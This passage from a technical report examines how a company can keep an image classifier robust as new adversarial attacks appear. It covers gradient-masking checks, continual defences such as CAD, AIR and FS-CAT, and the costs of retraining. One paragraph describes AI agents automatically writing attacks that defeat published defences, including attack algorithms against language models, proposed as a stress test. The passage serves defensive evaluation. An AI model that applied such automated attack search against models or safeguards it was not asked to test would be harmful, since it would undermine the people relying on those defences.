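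Some networks trained first on other attacks show large accuracy gains only under attacks that are not part of AutoAttack, a pattern that masking could produce. For a network trained only on kaleidoscope attacks, ALR with λ at 0.5 raised accuracy from 0% to 27.9% under StAdv and from 0.8% to 63.3% under ReColor, but accuracy stayed at zero under l-infinity attacks and below 0.1% under l2 attacks.

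A network's robustness to StAdv and ReColor may be real even if the network does not resist arbitrary pixel noise, because StAdv can only displace pixels and ReColor can only change colours consistently. A network trained on StAdv without ALR had 56% accuracy under StAdv and 0.07% under l-infinity.

The results for networks trained on elastic attacks are also puzzling. Their StAdv accuracy jumped between 18% and 51% as λ changed under ALR, but stayed near 7% under variation regularization, even though the two methods penalise almost the same quantity.

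Smaller logits could also weaken StAdv without affecting PGD much. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, or its direction in the l2 case, so the gradient's size hardly matters. The original StAdv attack balances a classification objective against a penalty on uneven pixel movement. Dividing the logits by ten shrinks the objective but not the penalty, so the search puts more weight on smoothness relative to fooling the network. If its version of StAdv keeps this penalty, the company can check for this by multiplying the logits by ten before running the attack. This doesn't change the network's decisions, so any additional success means that the original search was too weak.

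As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a stronger StAdv test of the ALR networks. The company's models could still meet its policy under such a test, but their margins are small. The first model has a union accuracy of 31.27%, and the grace-period policy requires 30%. If a stronger search fooled it on 128 more of the 10,000 test images, it would no longer comply. After the StAdv update, one of the two ALR networks would miss the stricter limit with 84 more failures, and the other with 5 more.

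Later union results depend less on StAdv. After the third update, AutoAttack had already found most of the failures of the network with error-weighted replay and ALR. The network had 58.5% accuracy under StAdv, but its union accuracy was 34.9%, just below its l-infinity accuracy of 36.4%.

### Chance and the choice of checkpoint

Even a perfect search can overstate robustness if the defender uses its results to choose which network to report. Dai and colleagues chose their checkpoints using the same attacks and settings as in training, and their description doesn't mention separate validation images. If they used the test set to choose, the reported accuracies on known attacks are slightly too high.

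Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy tends to overstate its true accuracy, especially when there are few test images. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% and their measurement errors are independent. The highest-scoring one will appear about 0.8 points better than it is on 10,000 images, and about 2.4 points better on 1,000. The inflation is usually smaller for real checkpoints from one training run, because they tend to fail on the same images. Choosing with a weak attack also favours any checkpoint whose gradients happen to make that attack fail. The company should run a stronger attack on the best three or four checkpoints before picking one.

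The 2025 results also don't include a measure of variation between training runs, and testing on more images can't provide one. Suppose two networks are attacked on the same 10,000 images, and only network A resists the attack on 520 of them, while only network B resists it on 400. A's accuracy under attack is then 1.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.3 points from the choice of test images, so A is very probably better than B. But this doesn't show that A's training method is better, because another run of each method might reverse the order.

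To compare methods, the company should train at least three networks with each and check whether the results overlap. It should treat differences of one or two points between single runs as ties. The 20-point gains on StAdv are too large to treat as ties, but the company should still check them with the stronger search.

### Searching harder

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five standard checks for gradient masking to its own defence, a network for CIFAR-10-sized images. The checks come from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues:

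| Warning sign | Result for this network |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | 76.8% accuracy after 1 step, 44.8% after 40 |
| Images made against another network work better | 70.1% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for direct attack |
| An attack with no real limit fails | 0% accuracy, so the attack succeeds |
| Random changes fool the network where PGD fails | none found in 100,000 tries per image |
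| Allowing larger changes doesn't help | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1% as the limit doubles |

The network shows none of the warning signs, but AutoAttack still lowered its accuracy to 39.4%, more than five points below the 40-step PGD result. Passing these checks means the gradients are useful, but the search may still miss many damaging images.

The company should therefore attack its model in several ways and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. For StAdv, a reasonable set of tests is:

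1. **More steps.** Run 20, 100 and 500 steps and see whether accuracy settles. In *MemLoss* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network scored 52.23% after 40 PGD steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500, so longer searches would have added almost nothing.
2. **More starting points and step sizes.** Try at least ten random starts, with steps several times larger and smaller than the usual size.
3. **Other losses.** Use cross-entropy, the difference between the top two logits, and a version of that difference divided by the spread of the logits. The last doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.
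4. **Transferred images.** Run StAdv against the network trained without ALR, which it fools on 98% of images, and submit those images to the ALR network.
5. **Queries without gradients.** Search over pixel displacements using only the model's outputs.
6. **Greater strength.** Increase the permitted displacement until accuracy approaches zero. If it levels off well above zero, the search is failing.

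Accuracy that levels off as attack steps increase isn't sufficient evidence of robustness. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. In an outside test, Mosbach added 1,000 random restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. That test used 1,000 images, so some of the drop may be sampling error.

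Trying different attacks can matter more than repeating the same one. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), even 1,000 restarts of a 50-step PGD attack left a network's accuracy higher than AutoAttack did. Several other attacks on the same network, including one that rescales the logits, gave accuracies between 50.9% and 51.5%. Such close agreement among different attacks is good evidence that the estimate is about right.

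Transferred and query-only attacks are most informative when they succeed. If the transferred StAdv images fool the ALR network more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak. If they fail, they may just be better suited to the network they were made on. In the MNIST tests by Mosbach and colleagues, an attack that estimates gradients from queries cut the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 54.1%. That drop was a useful warning, but a thorough gradient search cut accuracy much further, to 5.0%.

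### Attacks designed for the defence

A standard set of attacks can miss a weakness that is specific to one defence. The tester has to work out how the defence might interfere with an attack's search for images that fool the model, and adapt the search to it. For ALR, the tester could try a two-stage StAdv attack that first maximises the distance between the altered and original logits, to escape any flat region, and then switches to the classification loss. The company could also start the second stage from images that fooled an earlier version of the model.

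Such attacks have a long record of success. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a person usually writes attack code for the particular defence and then runs it.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to produce images that defeated it. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones written for a course. One agent defeated 75% of the course defences and 13% of the real ones. Another defeated 54% and 21%. Supplying a published attack on the same defence didn't help much. The paper is from March 2025, and models have since become far more capable, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

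In *Claudini* (2026), agents that repeatedly proposed and tested attacks on language models produced algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that defences should at least withstand this kind of automated search. The same procedure would suit StAdv because a program can check whether each image is within the limit and whether the model mislabels it. The company could give an agent its model, the StAdv code and a fixed computing budget, then keep any attack that works on images the agent hasn't seen. One such attack would be enough to correct the robustness estimate, though failure to find one would be only weak evidence that the model is robust.

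### Running old attacks again after every update

Each update changes the weights, so evidence about the old model's gradients doesn't carry over to the new one. Updating can also distort the gradients. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* compares networks that learned new classes in stages with networks trained on all the classes together. When the staged networks replayed only a few stored images, their gradients pointed in noticeably different directions from those of the jointly trained networks. Storing more images reduced the difference. The company replays attacks on its full training set, so it avoids this cause of distortion, but it still needs to test for gradient masking.

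Software developers rerun old tests after every change to catch faults that they have already fixed once. The company can do the same with attacks. For every known type, its test suite should include the official strength, the strongest search found so far, the random seeds, and the results for each image. After an update, it should:

1. Attack the new weights afresh with every known type, using the saved search settings.
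2. Submit the altered images that fooled earlier versions.
3. Compare the results image by image, as well as in total.
4. Repeat the stronger searches on images that survived.
5. Reject the update if union error or clean error exceeds its limit.

Saved images can't replace fresh attacks, since a network may learn to classify those images correctly and remain vulnerable to others of the same type. They are still useful as a transferred attack that takes little compute. If a saved image fools the new model where the fresh attack failed, the fresh attack missed a weakness, and the company should count that image as one of the model's failures.

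When someone finds a stronger search, the company should also run it on the previous model. Suppose StAdv accuracy was 55% before an update and 48% after, but the second test used five times as many steps. If the old model also scores 48% under the longer search, the update caused no net loss of accuracy, and the earlier 55% was too high.

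## Updating from a few captured examples

For every update so far, the company has had a program that runs the new attack. Suppose instead that on day 10 it finds 80 strange photographs in its logs that fooled the classifier, and nobody knows how the attacker made them. This is the problem behind adversarial resilience, the harder goal that Dai and colleagues simplified into CAR in 2024.

A defender with only captured photographs can't generate new attacked images as the network's weights change, so the network trains on the same 80 images in every epoch. It may learn to label all 80 correctly and still fail on the next photograph the attacker alters in the same way.

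### Missing labels, scarce images and planted ones

Captured images come without correct labels, which the classification loss needs, and without the unaltered originals, which TRADES and ALR also need. Dai and colleagues suggest using a detector to find attacked images and asking people to label a few of them, or using a generative model to approximate the originals. An attacker could try to fool the detector or the generative model, so these would also have to be robust.

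Human labelling can also introduce errors, because a mislabelled image looks like a successful attack. Suppose people label 1,000 suspicious images, of which 60 really fooled the classifier, and they mislabel 2%. About 19 of the other 940, which the classifier got right, get a wrong label, and the company counts them as successful attacks because the classifier disagrees with the label. It ends up with 79 "attacks", about a quarter of them wrongly labelled. A second person should therefore check every image on which the first label and the classifier disagree.

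Having only a few captured images is a separate problem. Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks needed many attacked images to become robust. Waiting for more images is risky, since each new one may be another successful attack.

An attacker who knows that the company trains on suspicious images can also plant some. If the company takes its labels from user reports, for instance, the attacker could submit ordinary photographs of ships and report that they show aeroplanes. Training on those reports would lower clean accuracy on ships.

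Test-time adaptation methods let a deployed network adjust itself to the unlabelled images it receives, for example by recalculating the averages it uses to normalise its internal values. This gives anyone who sends images some influence over the network. Dai and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wu and others that attackers can poison test-time adaptation. Yuhang Zhou and Zhongyun Hua add in *Defense without Forgetting* that defences of this kind adapt to the current attack but do nothing to preserve resistance to earlier ones.

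A model that learns from incoming images can lose robustness even when nobody is attacking it. If an attacker waits a month, training on ordinary photographs in the meantime may leave the model less resistant to attack than it was at release.

### How Continual Adversarial Defense works

In *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023), Wang, Ling and colleagues propose CAD, a system that learns from a handful of labelled, captured attack images. They require the defence to adapt to new attacks without forgetting old ones, learn from few examples, use little memory, and stay accurate on both clean and attacked images. They assume that web crawlers, security staff and users supply the attacked images with correct labels, so CAD doesn't address missing labels or poisoning.

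CAD leaves the deployed classifier, called the target model, unchanged. It adds a defence model for attacked images and a small network that decides how much weight each of the two should get. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Train the defence model.** Before deployment, run PGD against the target model on all the training images, and train the defence model on the results.
2. **Reserve space for later attacks.** During this training, add spare "virtual" classes to the final layer. Blend the internal features of images from different classes and train the network to assign the blends to the virtual classes. This packs the real classes more tightly and leaves room between them.
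3. **Collect captures.** When enough labelled images of a new attack have arrived, discard those that the defence model already labels correctly.
4. **Give the new attack its own classes.** With N classes, an image of class y under attack number i gets the label y + N × i.
5. **Fine-tune only the new part of the final layer.** The rest of the defence model stays frozen, which limits both overfitting and forgetting.
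6. **Store one average per class.** CAD saves the average features of each class under each attack, called a prototype, and trains on the saved prototypes during later updates. It can then delete the captured images.
7. **Combine the models.** The small network assigns weights w₁ and w₂ to the target model's logits f_t(x) and the defence model's logits f_i(x):

$$\text{logits}(x) = w_1 f_t(x) + w_2 f_i(x)$$

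In CIFAR-10, "ship" is class 8, so a ship image altered by the second new attack gets the label 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. When the system classifies an image, it divides the predicted label by 10 and keeps the remainder, which turns 28 back into 8. The owner therefore sees "ship" regardless of which attack the network predicted.

The weighting network learns from images with artificial disturbances and needs no examples of real attacks. The prototypes take up about 25 kilobytes per attack on CIFAR-10. A version of CAD without the memory limit, which keeps the attacked images and trains a separate model for each attack, needs well over 200 megabytes per attack.

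### CAD's results

In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues tested CAD on a sequence of ten attacks, starting with PGD. Each later stage supplied ten images per class, or 100 images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100. Fine-tuning took four epochs. The table gives clean accuracy and the range of accuracies across the ten attacks. DMAT is adversarial training with extra synthetic images, and ADP is a purifier.

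| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.8% | 55.8–60.7% | 76.2% | 45.5–49.6% |
| DMAT | 92.4% | 71.7–76.0% | 75.9% | 64.1–66.4% |
| ADP | 80.5% | 79.1–85.4% | 74.1% | 71.8–77.2% |
| CAD | 95.8% | 83.8–95.8% | 88.1% | 76.2–83.7% |
| CAD, 1,000 images per class | 96.0% | 94.1–95.7% | 87.8% | 81.4–84.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the full system was 94.7% accurate under BIM, the third new attack. Accuracy fell to 88.2% without stored prototypes and to 78.5% without the reserved space. With a single captured image per class, accuracy was still 90.2%.

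The defence model had little left to learn from the ten BIM images behind that last figure. BIM is essentially PGD without the random starting point, and the model had already trained on PGD versions of the whole training set. CAD did worst under FGSM, at 83.8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the distinctive noise that a single large step produces. If changing the step size within one attack type lowers accuracy by about ten points, a spatial attack could lower it far more.

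### The attacks stayed the same type, and so did their target

Dai and colleagues objected in 2025 that CAD's attacks all belong to one l-infinity threat model and differ only in how they search it. This is correct for the early experiments, in which every attack had the same limit of 8/255. Wang and colleagues have since added l0, l1 and l2 attacks to the CIFAR-10 sequence, so the objection now applies only to ImageNet-100, where every attack in the latest version is an l-infinity attack. Neither sequence includes an attack like StAdv or ReColor, so the company's case remains untested.

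More seriously, the attacks never target CAD. Wang and colleagues compute every attacked image against the fixed target model, in both training and testing. They assume the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and training data but doesn't know a defence exists. CAD's 95.8% accuracy under PGD therefore measures how well it handles images made for another network. It isn't comparable with the robust accuracies of 50% to 70% that other defences get when the attacker uses the defences' own gradients.

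The baselines' test was probably harder than CAD's. TRADES's accuracy is 29 points lower on PGD images than on clean ones, which is typical of a direct attack. Images made against an ordinary network usually reduce an adversarially trained network's accuracy much less. If Wang and colleagues did attack the baselines directly, much of CAD's lead comes from the difference between the tests.

The defence model also seems to rely on clues from the attack itself. Without the weighting network, it labelled 95.8% of PGD images correctly but only 55.9% of unaltered ones. A network that recognised the objects should do better on unaltered photographs. The defence model probably does better on PGD images because PGD's changes depend on the correct label and the fixed target model, forming a pattern from which it can partly infer the label. An attacker who targeted a different model would change that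 pattern.

An attack designed for CAD could also exploit the weighting network. If a small extra change made the network treat an attacked image as clean, CAD would rely on the undefended target model, which PGD fools easily. CAD may still help against attackers who keep reusing images made for the old model, as many may do, but it gives the company little assurance about an attacker who notices that those images have stopped working and tries something else.

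### Pseudo-replay in place of old attack data

Zhou and Hua's method, AIR, addresses a different shortage, that of data on earlier attacks. It trains the updated network to imitate its previous version on altered copies of the new attacked images. AIR still needs a program for the new attack, so it couldn't learn from 80 photographs produced by an unknown attack, but it could help a defender who can no longer replay earlier attacks.

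The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_{\text{SD}}\,(L_{\text{IR}} + L_{\text{AR}}) + \lambda_{\text{Reg}}\,L_{\text{Reg}}$$

L_AT is the adversarial training loss on the new attack. L_IR is the KL divergence between the old and new networks' outputs on noisy, randomly cropped or rotated copies. These alterations disrupt the new attack's pattern but leave the object recognisable, so the comparison captures some of the old network's general behaviour.

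L_AR makes the same comparison on blends of two attacked images, with between 30% and 70% of each. Zhou and Hua first tried blending the old network's outputs for the two separate images, but training sometimes collapsed. They got better results by running the old network on the blended image. L_Reg trains the new network to give similar outputs for an attacked image and its noisy copy.

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks learned PGD, then FGSM, then clean images. These are their accuracies at the end:

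| Method | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 21.9% | 36.8% | 84.6% |
| Frozen features | 44.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| AIR | 42.4% | 52.4% | 76.7% |
| Joint training | 44.4% | 51.4% | 70.6% |

AIR nearly doubled the accuracy retained under PGD but lowered accuracy on clean images by eight points. Freezing the network's features and retraining only the final layer, a much simpler method, preserved slightly more robustness than AIR. When the order was reversed, however, freezing left clean accuracy at 38.0%, compared with 75.8% for AIR, because features learned from clean images were poorly suited to resisting attacks.

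This matters for CAD, which also freezes its features after the first stage. Freezing works when features learned from the first attack also suit later attacks, as with PGD followed by FGSM. Features learned from PGD may not suit an attack that moves pixels, and CAD's small updates to the final layer can't change those features.

AIR's benefit varies by dataset. With the attacks in the same order on MNIST, it raised final PGD accuracy from 2.7% to 91.6%. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy only from 19.5% to 23.1%, although joint training did no better, at 21.3%. All of these attacks search within the same kind of l-infinity limit, so these experiments don't test AIR on a new attack type either.

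Wang and colleagues criticise AIR for its poor accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But AIR's accuracies under PGD are close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues measured under direct attack, which suggests that Zhou and Hua directly attacked the updated networks. If so, AIR's 42% is more informative than CAD's 96%.

### Few-shot continual adversarial training

A different team, Wang and colleagues, presented a few-shot method called FS-CAT in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* at the CVPR conference in June 2026. They had argued in their earlier paper on defence routing that continual methods forget earlier defences whether they replay data or restrict changes to shared weights. The new setting is harder because the defender gets only a few adversarial examples at each stage and can't go back to the old ones. FS-CAT has three parts.

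The **adversarial margin loss** prepares the network before any new attack appears. An image's margin is its logit for the correct class minus the highest other logit, so an image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a margin of 3. The margin is zero on the boundary between two classes. For each clean image, training searches for the nearest point on the boundary and increases the image's distance from the boundary. Later attacks must therefore change the image more to produce a wrong label.

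**Prototype replay** replaces stored images. CAD saves one average per class, whereas FS-CAT fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the features of each class under each attack. During later updates, FS-CAT draws artificial features from these clusters and trains the final layer on them. In the paper's supplementary materials, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that features drawn this way were closer to real FGSM features than those from a single Gaussian, with an average distance of 0.87 compared with 1.42. The fit must still be rough, because dividing ten images among four clusters leaves two or three for each.

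The **multi-domain balanced loss** stops any one old attack from dominating an update. It measures how much the replay losses for the earlier attacks differ, and moves the weights in a direction that works for most of those attacks.

The main short sequence is FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. The next table shows accuracy on the full 1,000-class ImageNet as the number of captured images falls. SSEAT is the strongest competing method.

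| Method and captures per attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-CAT, 10 images from every class | 64.5% | 42.7% | 33.5% | 36.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| FS-CAT, 10 random classes only | 58.6% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 29.5% | 25.8% | 25.7% |
| FS-CAT, 10 random classes, 0–10 images each | 53.2% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 25.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| SSEAT, 10 random classes, 0–10 images each | 38.9% | 24.2% | 18.3% | 19.9% | 15.1% | 16.3% |

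A "few-shot" update with ten images from each of 1,000 classes still needs 10,000 captured attacks, and few companies would want to wait for that many. The bottom two rows are closer to the company's case, with perhaps 50 images per attack. FS-CAT kept most of its accuracy there even though 990 classes had no examples, so much of its robustness must come from earlier training. The supplementary tests don't show how much the captured images add, because they don't include the same prepared network without them.

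The order of the attacks made little difference. Starting the sequence with CW and ending with PGD changed accuracy under each attack by no more than two points. The length of the sequence mattered more. Clean accuracy was 64.5% after five attacks and 50.3% after ten, while accuracy under FGSM was 42.7% and 27.6%. The CAD paper reports that its method's performance levelled off as attacks accumulated, and suggests that the method could become a lasting defence after enough of them. The decline in FS-CAT is a reason to doubt that this would hold for other methods or more varied attacks.

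### Strange numbers in the few-shot tests

Some of FS-CAT's published accuracies are hard to reconcile with direct attacks on the updated network. Under 50-step PGD on ImageNet, the supplementary materials list 55.8% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 27.7% at 8/255. The larger limit allows every image that the smaller one does, so a working attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. Swapped labels would explain this discrepancy, but not why accuracy is higher after 50 steps than after 20 at both limits.

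The CIFAR-10 results are suspiciously good. With ten images per class, FS-CAT reached 70.8% under AutoAttack and 78.1% on clean images. Even the plain adversarial training baseline scored 60.4% in the few-shot test. Full l-infinity training, with no cap on the number of attacked images, gave only about 51% under AutoAttack in the 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues. The few-shot attacks may have had a smaller perturbation limit or been computed against a different network. Until someone attacks the final weights directly, the comparison with SSEAT is more believable than the accuracies, though it could change too.

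Most attacks in the sequence are also search procedures that the defender could run without any captured examples. Wang and colleagues did test a sequence of three distance bounds, and reached 38.3% accuracy under l-infinity, 31.5% under l2 and 28.2% under l1. This is better evidence of learning new attack types, although none of the attacks under these bounds moves pixels or shifts colours. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the defence for future work.

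### From 80 photographs to an attack program

The company's best option is to work out how the attack was made and write a program that reproduces it, so that it can use its existing update procedure. Dai and colleagues point out that knowing the attack's formulation removes the problems of missing labels and poisoning, because the company no longer trains on the captured images. An attacker can't corrupt the labels, but can still plant decoys that lead the company to train against the wrong attack.

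Dai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recovering from a secret attack would require a monitoring system to detect and reproduce it, and they left this to future work. The following steps are a reasonable but untested plan.

1. **Set the images aside.** Nothing from the logs should enter training automatically. Limit how many images any one account can contribute, so that a single attacker can't supply most of the evidence.
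2. **Label them twice.** Two people should label each image without seeing the classifier's answer. With 80 images this takes an hour or so.
3. **Look for originals.** Attackers often start from public photographs, so an image search may find the unaltered version. Even five or ten pairs would help a great deal.
4. **Compare each pair.** The definitions of the attack types suggest what to look for, as the table below shows.
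5. **Fit the likely types.** For each candidate, search for the weakest setting that turns the original into the captured image. The right type should reproduce it closely at a low strength.
6. **Run the attack on the company's own images.** It should fool the deployed model about as often as the attacker did, and the results should look similar to a person.
7. **Update with replay of all known attacks,** then attack the new weights afresh.

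| Difference from the original | Likely attack type |
|---|---|
| Nearly every pixel value changes by a similar small amount | l-infinity |
| A few values change a lot | l0 or l1 |
| Edges shift, but flat areas stay the same | StAdv or elastic |
| All pixels of one colour become the same new colour | ReColor |
| Changes form wave patterns within small square blocks | JPEG |

If the company finds no originals, it can run its existing attack programs on thousands of its own images and train a small network to tell the attack types apart. That network can classify the 80 captures. It will always assign one of the types it was trained on, so a person should check the result, especially when the network's confidence is low or varies widely between images.

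About 30 of the captures should stay out of steps 3 to 6 and serve as a test. If the updated model labels 24 of them correctly, its accuracy is 80%, give or take about 15 points. A low score would show that the company had guessed the wrong attack or strength, but a high score is weaker evidence because the attacker made these images for the old model.

The attack may also combine types or be entirely new, and the company may not identify it within two days. In that case, the company could fine-tune on the double-checked captures mixed with examples of its known attacks. It would deploy the updated model only if the model maintains its clean accuracy in each class and its robustness to the old attacks on trusted test images. The company can also immediately block near-copies of the 80 photographs, which will stop an attacker who reuses them but not one who makes new ones.

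## Fine-tuning or retraining as attacks accumulate

Each time the company learns of another attack, it can fine-tune its deployed model or train a new one from scratch on every attack it knows. A new model has no earlier training to forget, but it takes much longer to produce. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tried both approaches on the same four attacks: l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor.

### What retraining gains

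The CIFAR-10 results below compare the fine-tuned sequence that started with l2 and used ALR throughout against three networks trained on all four attacks at once, one each with the MAX, AVG and random-draw rules.

| Method | Clean | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned sequence with ALR | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 |
| Retraining with MAX | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 |
| Retraining with AVG | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 |
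| Retraining with random draws | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 |

MAX retraining leads by 2.5 points on union accuracy, while the fine-tuned sequence leads by more than four points on average accuracy. Dai and colleagues take the high average as a sign that robustness carries over between well-chosen attacks, but only the fine-tuned network used the ALR penalty. Without ALR, error-weighted fine-tuning reached 54.4% average and 29.4% union accuracy, almost the same as random retraining, so ALR probably explains most of its lead in average accuracy. The choice of first attack can also matter. When l-infinity came first, fine-tuning without ALR reached 37.2% union accuracy, 6.5 points above random retraining.

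MAX retraining has a clearer advantage on the other two datasets. The last two columns show its lead in union accuracy over two kinds of fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | First attack | Union accuracy, MAX retraining | Lead over error-weighted updates with ALR | Lead over MAX updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 37.44 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 37.44 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
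| ImageNette | l2 | 55.31 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 55.31 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 18.74 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 19.15 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

A company that started with l-infinity and used MAX for its updates would gain about one point at most from retraining, while one that started with l2 could gain much more.

The two CIFAR-100 figures for MAX retraining also roughly show how much results vary by chance. Both networks were trained on the same four attacks together, and their union accuracies differ by 0.4 points. The corresponding pairs differ by 0.5 points for AVG and 1.0 for random draws, so gaps of a point or less are weak evidence of a real difference.

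### Training time

By the time the fourth attack appears, the company has already trained its first CIFAR-10 model and fine-tuned it twice. Fine-tuning it again takes 3.35 hours, compared with 12 to 13 for random retraining on all four attacks and 55 to 61 for MAX. The whole fine-tuned sequence took 26.86 hours, including 17.17 for the first model, which is longer than the roughly 13 hours for a single random retraining.

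A company that always retrains would have to do so each time a new attack is discovered. Including the first model, the training times in the appendix add up to about 43 hours for random retraining and 167 for MAX, compared with 21 for the fine-tuned sequence.

The ranges reflect inconsistent training times in the paper. The main text lists 61.09 hours for MAX retraining and 13.15 for random, while the appendix lists 55.54 and 12.41 for networks with the same accuracies. The appendix also lists a shorter time for the first ALR model, 11.15 hours. For random retraining on ImageNette, one appendix table lists 9.61 hours and another lists 4.58, with identical accuracies. The same method is faster per update whichever times are used, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

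The reported retraining times are also too low to plan with. For retraining, Dai and colleagues count only the time up to the best of the 100 epochs, but for each update they count all ten epochs. A company can't know in advance which epoch will be best, so it should plan for all 100. Ten epochs of MAX fine-tuning on four attacks took 8.45 hours, so a full MAX retraining would take about 85 hours. By the same calculation, a full random retraining would take about 23 hours. With a two-day grace period, the company could finish and test a random retraining, but a MAX retraining would be late.

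On CIFAR-100, MAX retraining took 101 hours, while the last ALR update took 3.4 hours. On ImageNette, MAX retraining took 14.6 hours and the last ALR update took about half an hour. A company with a model that small could therefore retrain with MAX and still meet its deadline.

### How long attackers can use an attack

Training is only part of the delay. Suppose the company faces n new attacks a year, attackers use each one for D days before the company discovers it, and the update takes U days. If these periods don't overlap, the share of the year in which attackers have an attack that the model hasn't trained on is

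$$\frac{n\,(D + U)}{365}$$

In the following illustration, the training times come from the CIFAR-10 experiments and the other numbers are invented.

| New attacks per year | Days before discovery | Exposed with a 3.35-hour update | Exposed with a 55.5-hour retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 33% | 35% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 3 | 10% | 17% |

If the company takes 30 days to find an attack, faster training hardly helps. Finding attacks within three days would help far more, even with the slow training method. Training speed matters most for attacks that the company learns about immediately, for example from a published paper.

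With larger models, updating can take longer than detection. At the speed of Croce and Hein's ImageNet fine-tuning, fine-tuning for ten epochs takes 5.6 days and retraining for 100 epochs takes 56, nearly twice the 30-day detection delay. With four attacks a year, the model would be exposed for 39% of the year with fine-tuning and 95% with retraining. As a rule, the company should work on reducing whichever is larger, the detection delay D or the update time U.

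The estimate leaves out the time needed to write and check the attack program. It also assumes that an update ends the exposure, although the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network still has 65% union error.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often new attack types appear, whether people or AI systems find them. The AI agents in earlier sections attacked particular defences or improved the search for attacks, so their results don't show how often they would invent a new kind of image change. If AI raised the rate to 12 a year while the detection delay stayed at 30 days, the company would be exposed almost all the time.

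### Finding attacks sooner

The search for unknown attacks needs to be selective because random checks find them slowly. Suppose a company classifies a million images a day, 20 of which are successful attacks, and staff check 2,000 images chosen at random. They have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one attack each day, so they would wait about 25 days on average to find one.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of all images for review and catches half of the attacks. Each day, the 10,000 flagged images include ten attacks, and staff who check 2,000 of those images have an 89% chance of seeing at least one attack. Checking every flagged image would take 28 hours of work a day at ten seconds each, but it would produce 80 examples in eight days, which might be enough to work out how the attack was made.

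The detector must also withstand attackers who know about it. *Learning to Verify* (2026) focuses on detecting attacked inputs and on testing the detector against white-box attackers who adapt to it. A company should test its own detector the same way, since an attack that evades the detector would never reach the reviewers.

Human review can also limit harm while the company prepares an update. A social media filter could hold flagged posts until someone checks them. Human review is too slow for a face-recognition lock, but the lock could require a passcode instead.

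### A case where one model cannot resist both attacks

Updating will eventually stop helping if no single model can resist the whole list. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this happens in their toy problem. In symbols, the class y is +1 or −1, and the strong feature x₀ and the d weak features are

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

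For example, if d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.02 in the direction of the class, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum is much more reliable because its mean is 200 and its standard deviation is 100, so it has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

The l-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04, which is enough to reverse the weak features' correlation with the label. The l1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2, just enough to flip the strong feature.

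| Rule | No attack | l-infinity | l1 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, even with more data or a larger network. After the l-infinity attack, an input from class +1 has a strong feature that is +1 with probability 95% and weak features that lean towards −1. An input from class −1 has exactly the same distribution after the l1 attacker flips its strong feature, so any answer that is right for one input is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the classes swapped.

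In a second theorem, the attacker rotates and shifts the image instead of making l1 changes, and can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Accuracy is then limited to 50% plus an amount proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

Real photographs contain many more useful features, and the conflict on CIFAR-10 was much milder. Separate networks trained on l-infinity and l1 attacks scored 71.0% and 66.2% against the attacks they were trained on. Without a conflict, one network could reach 66.2% union accuracy, but MAX training reached 61.1%. The MAX-trained network was large enough to fit its training data with 100% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that it may have memorised the training images because it couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. If so, adding parameters alone may not help.

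### How much room is left for improvement
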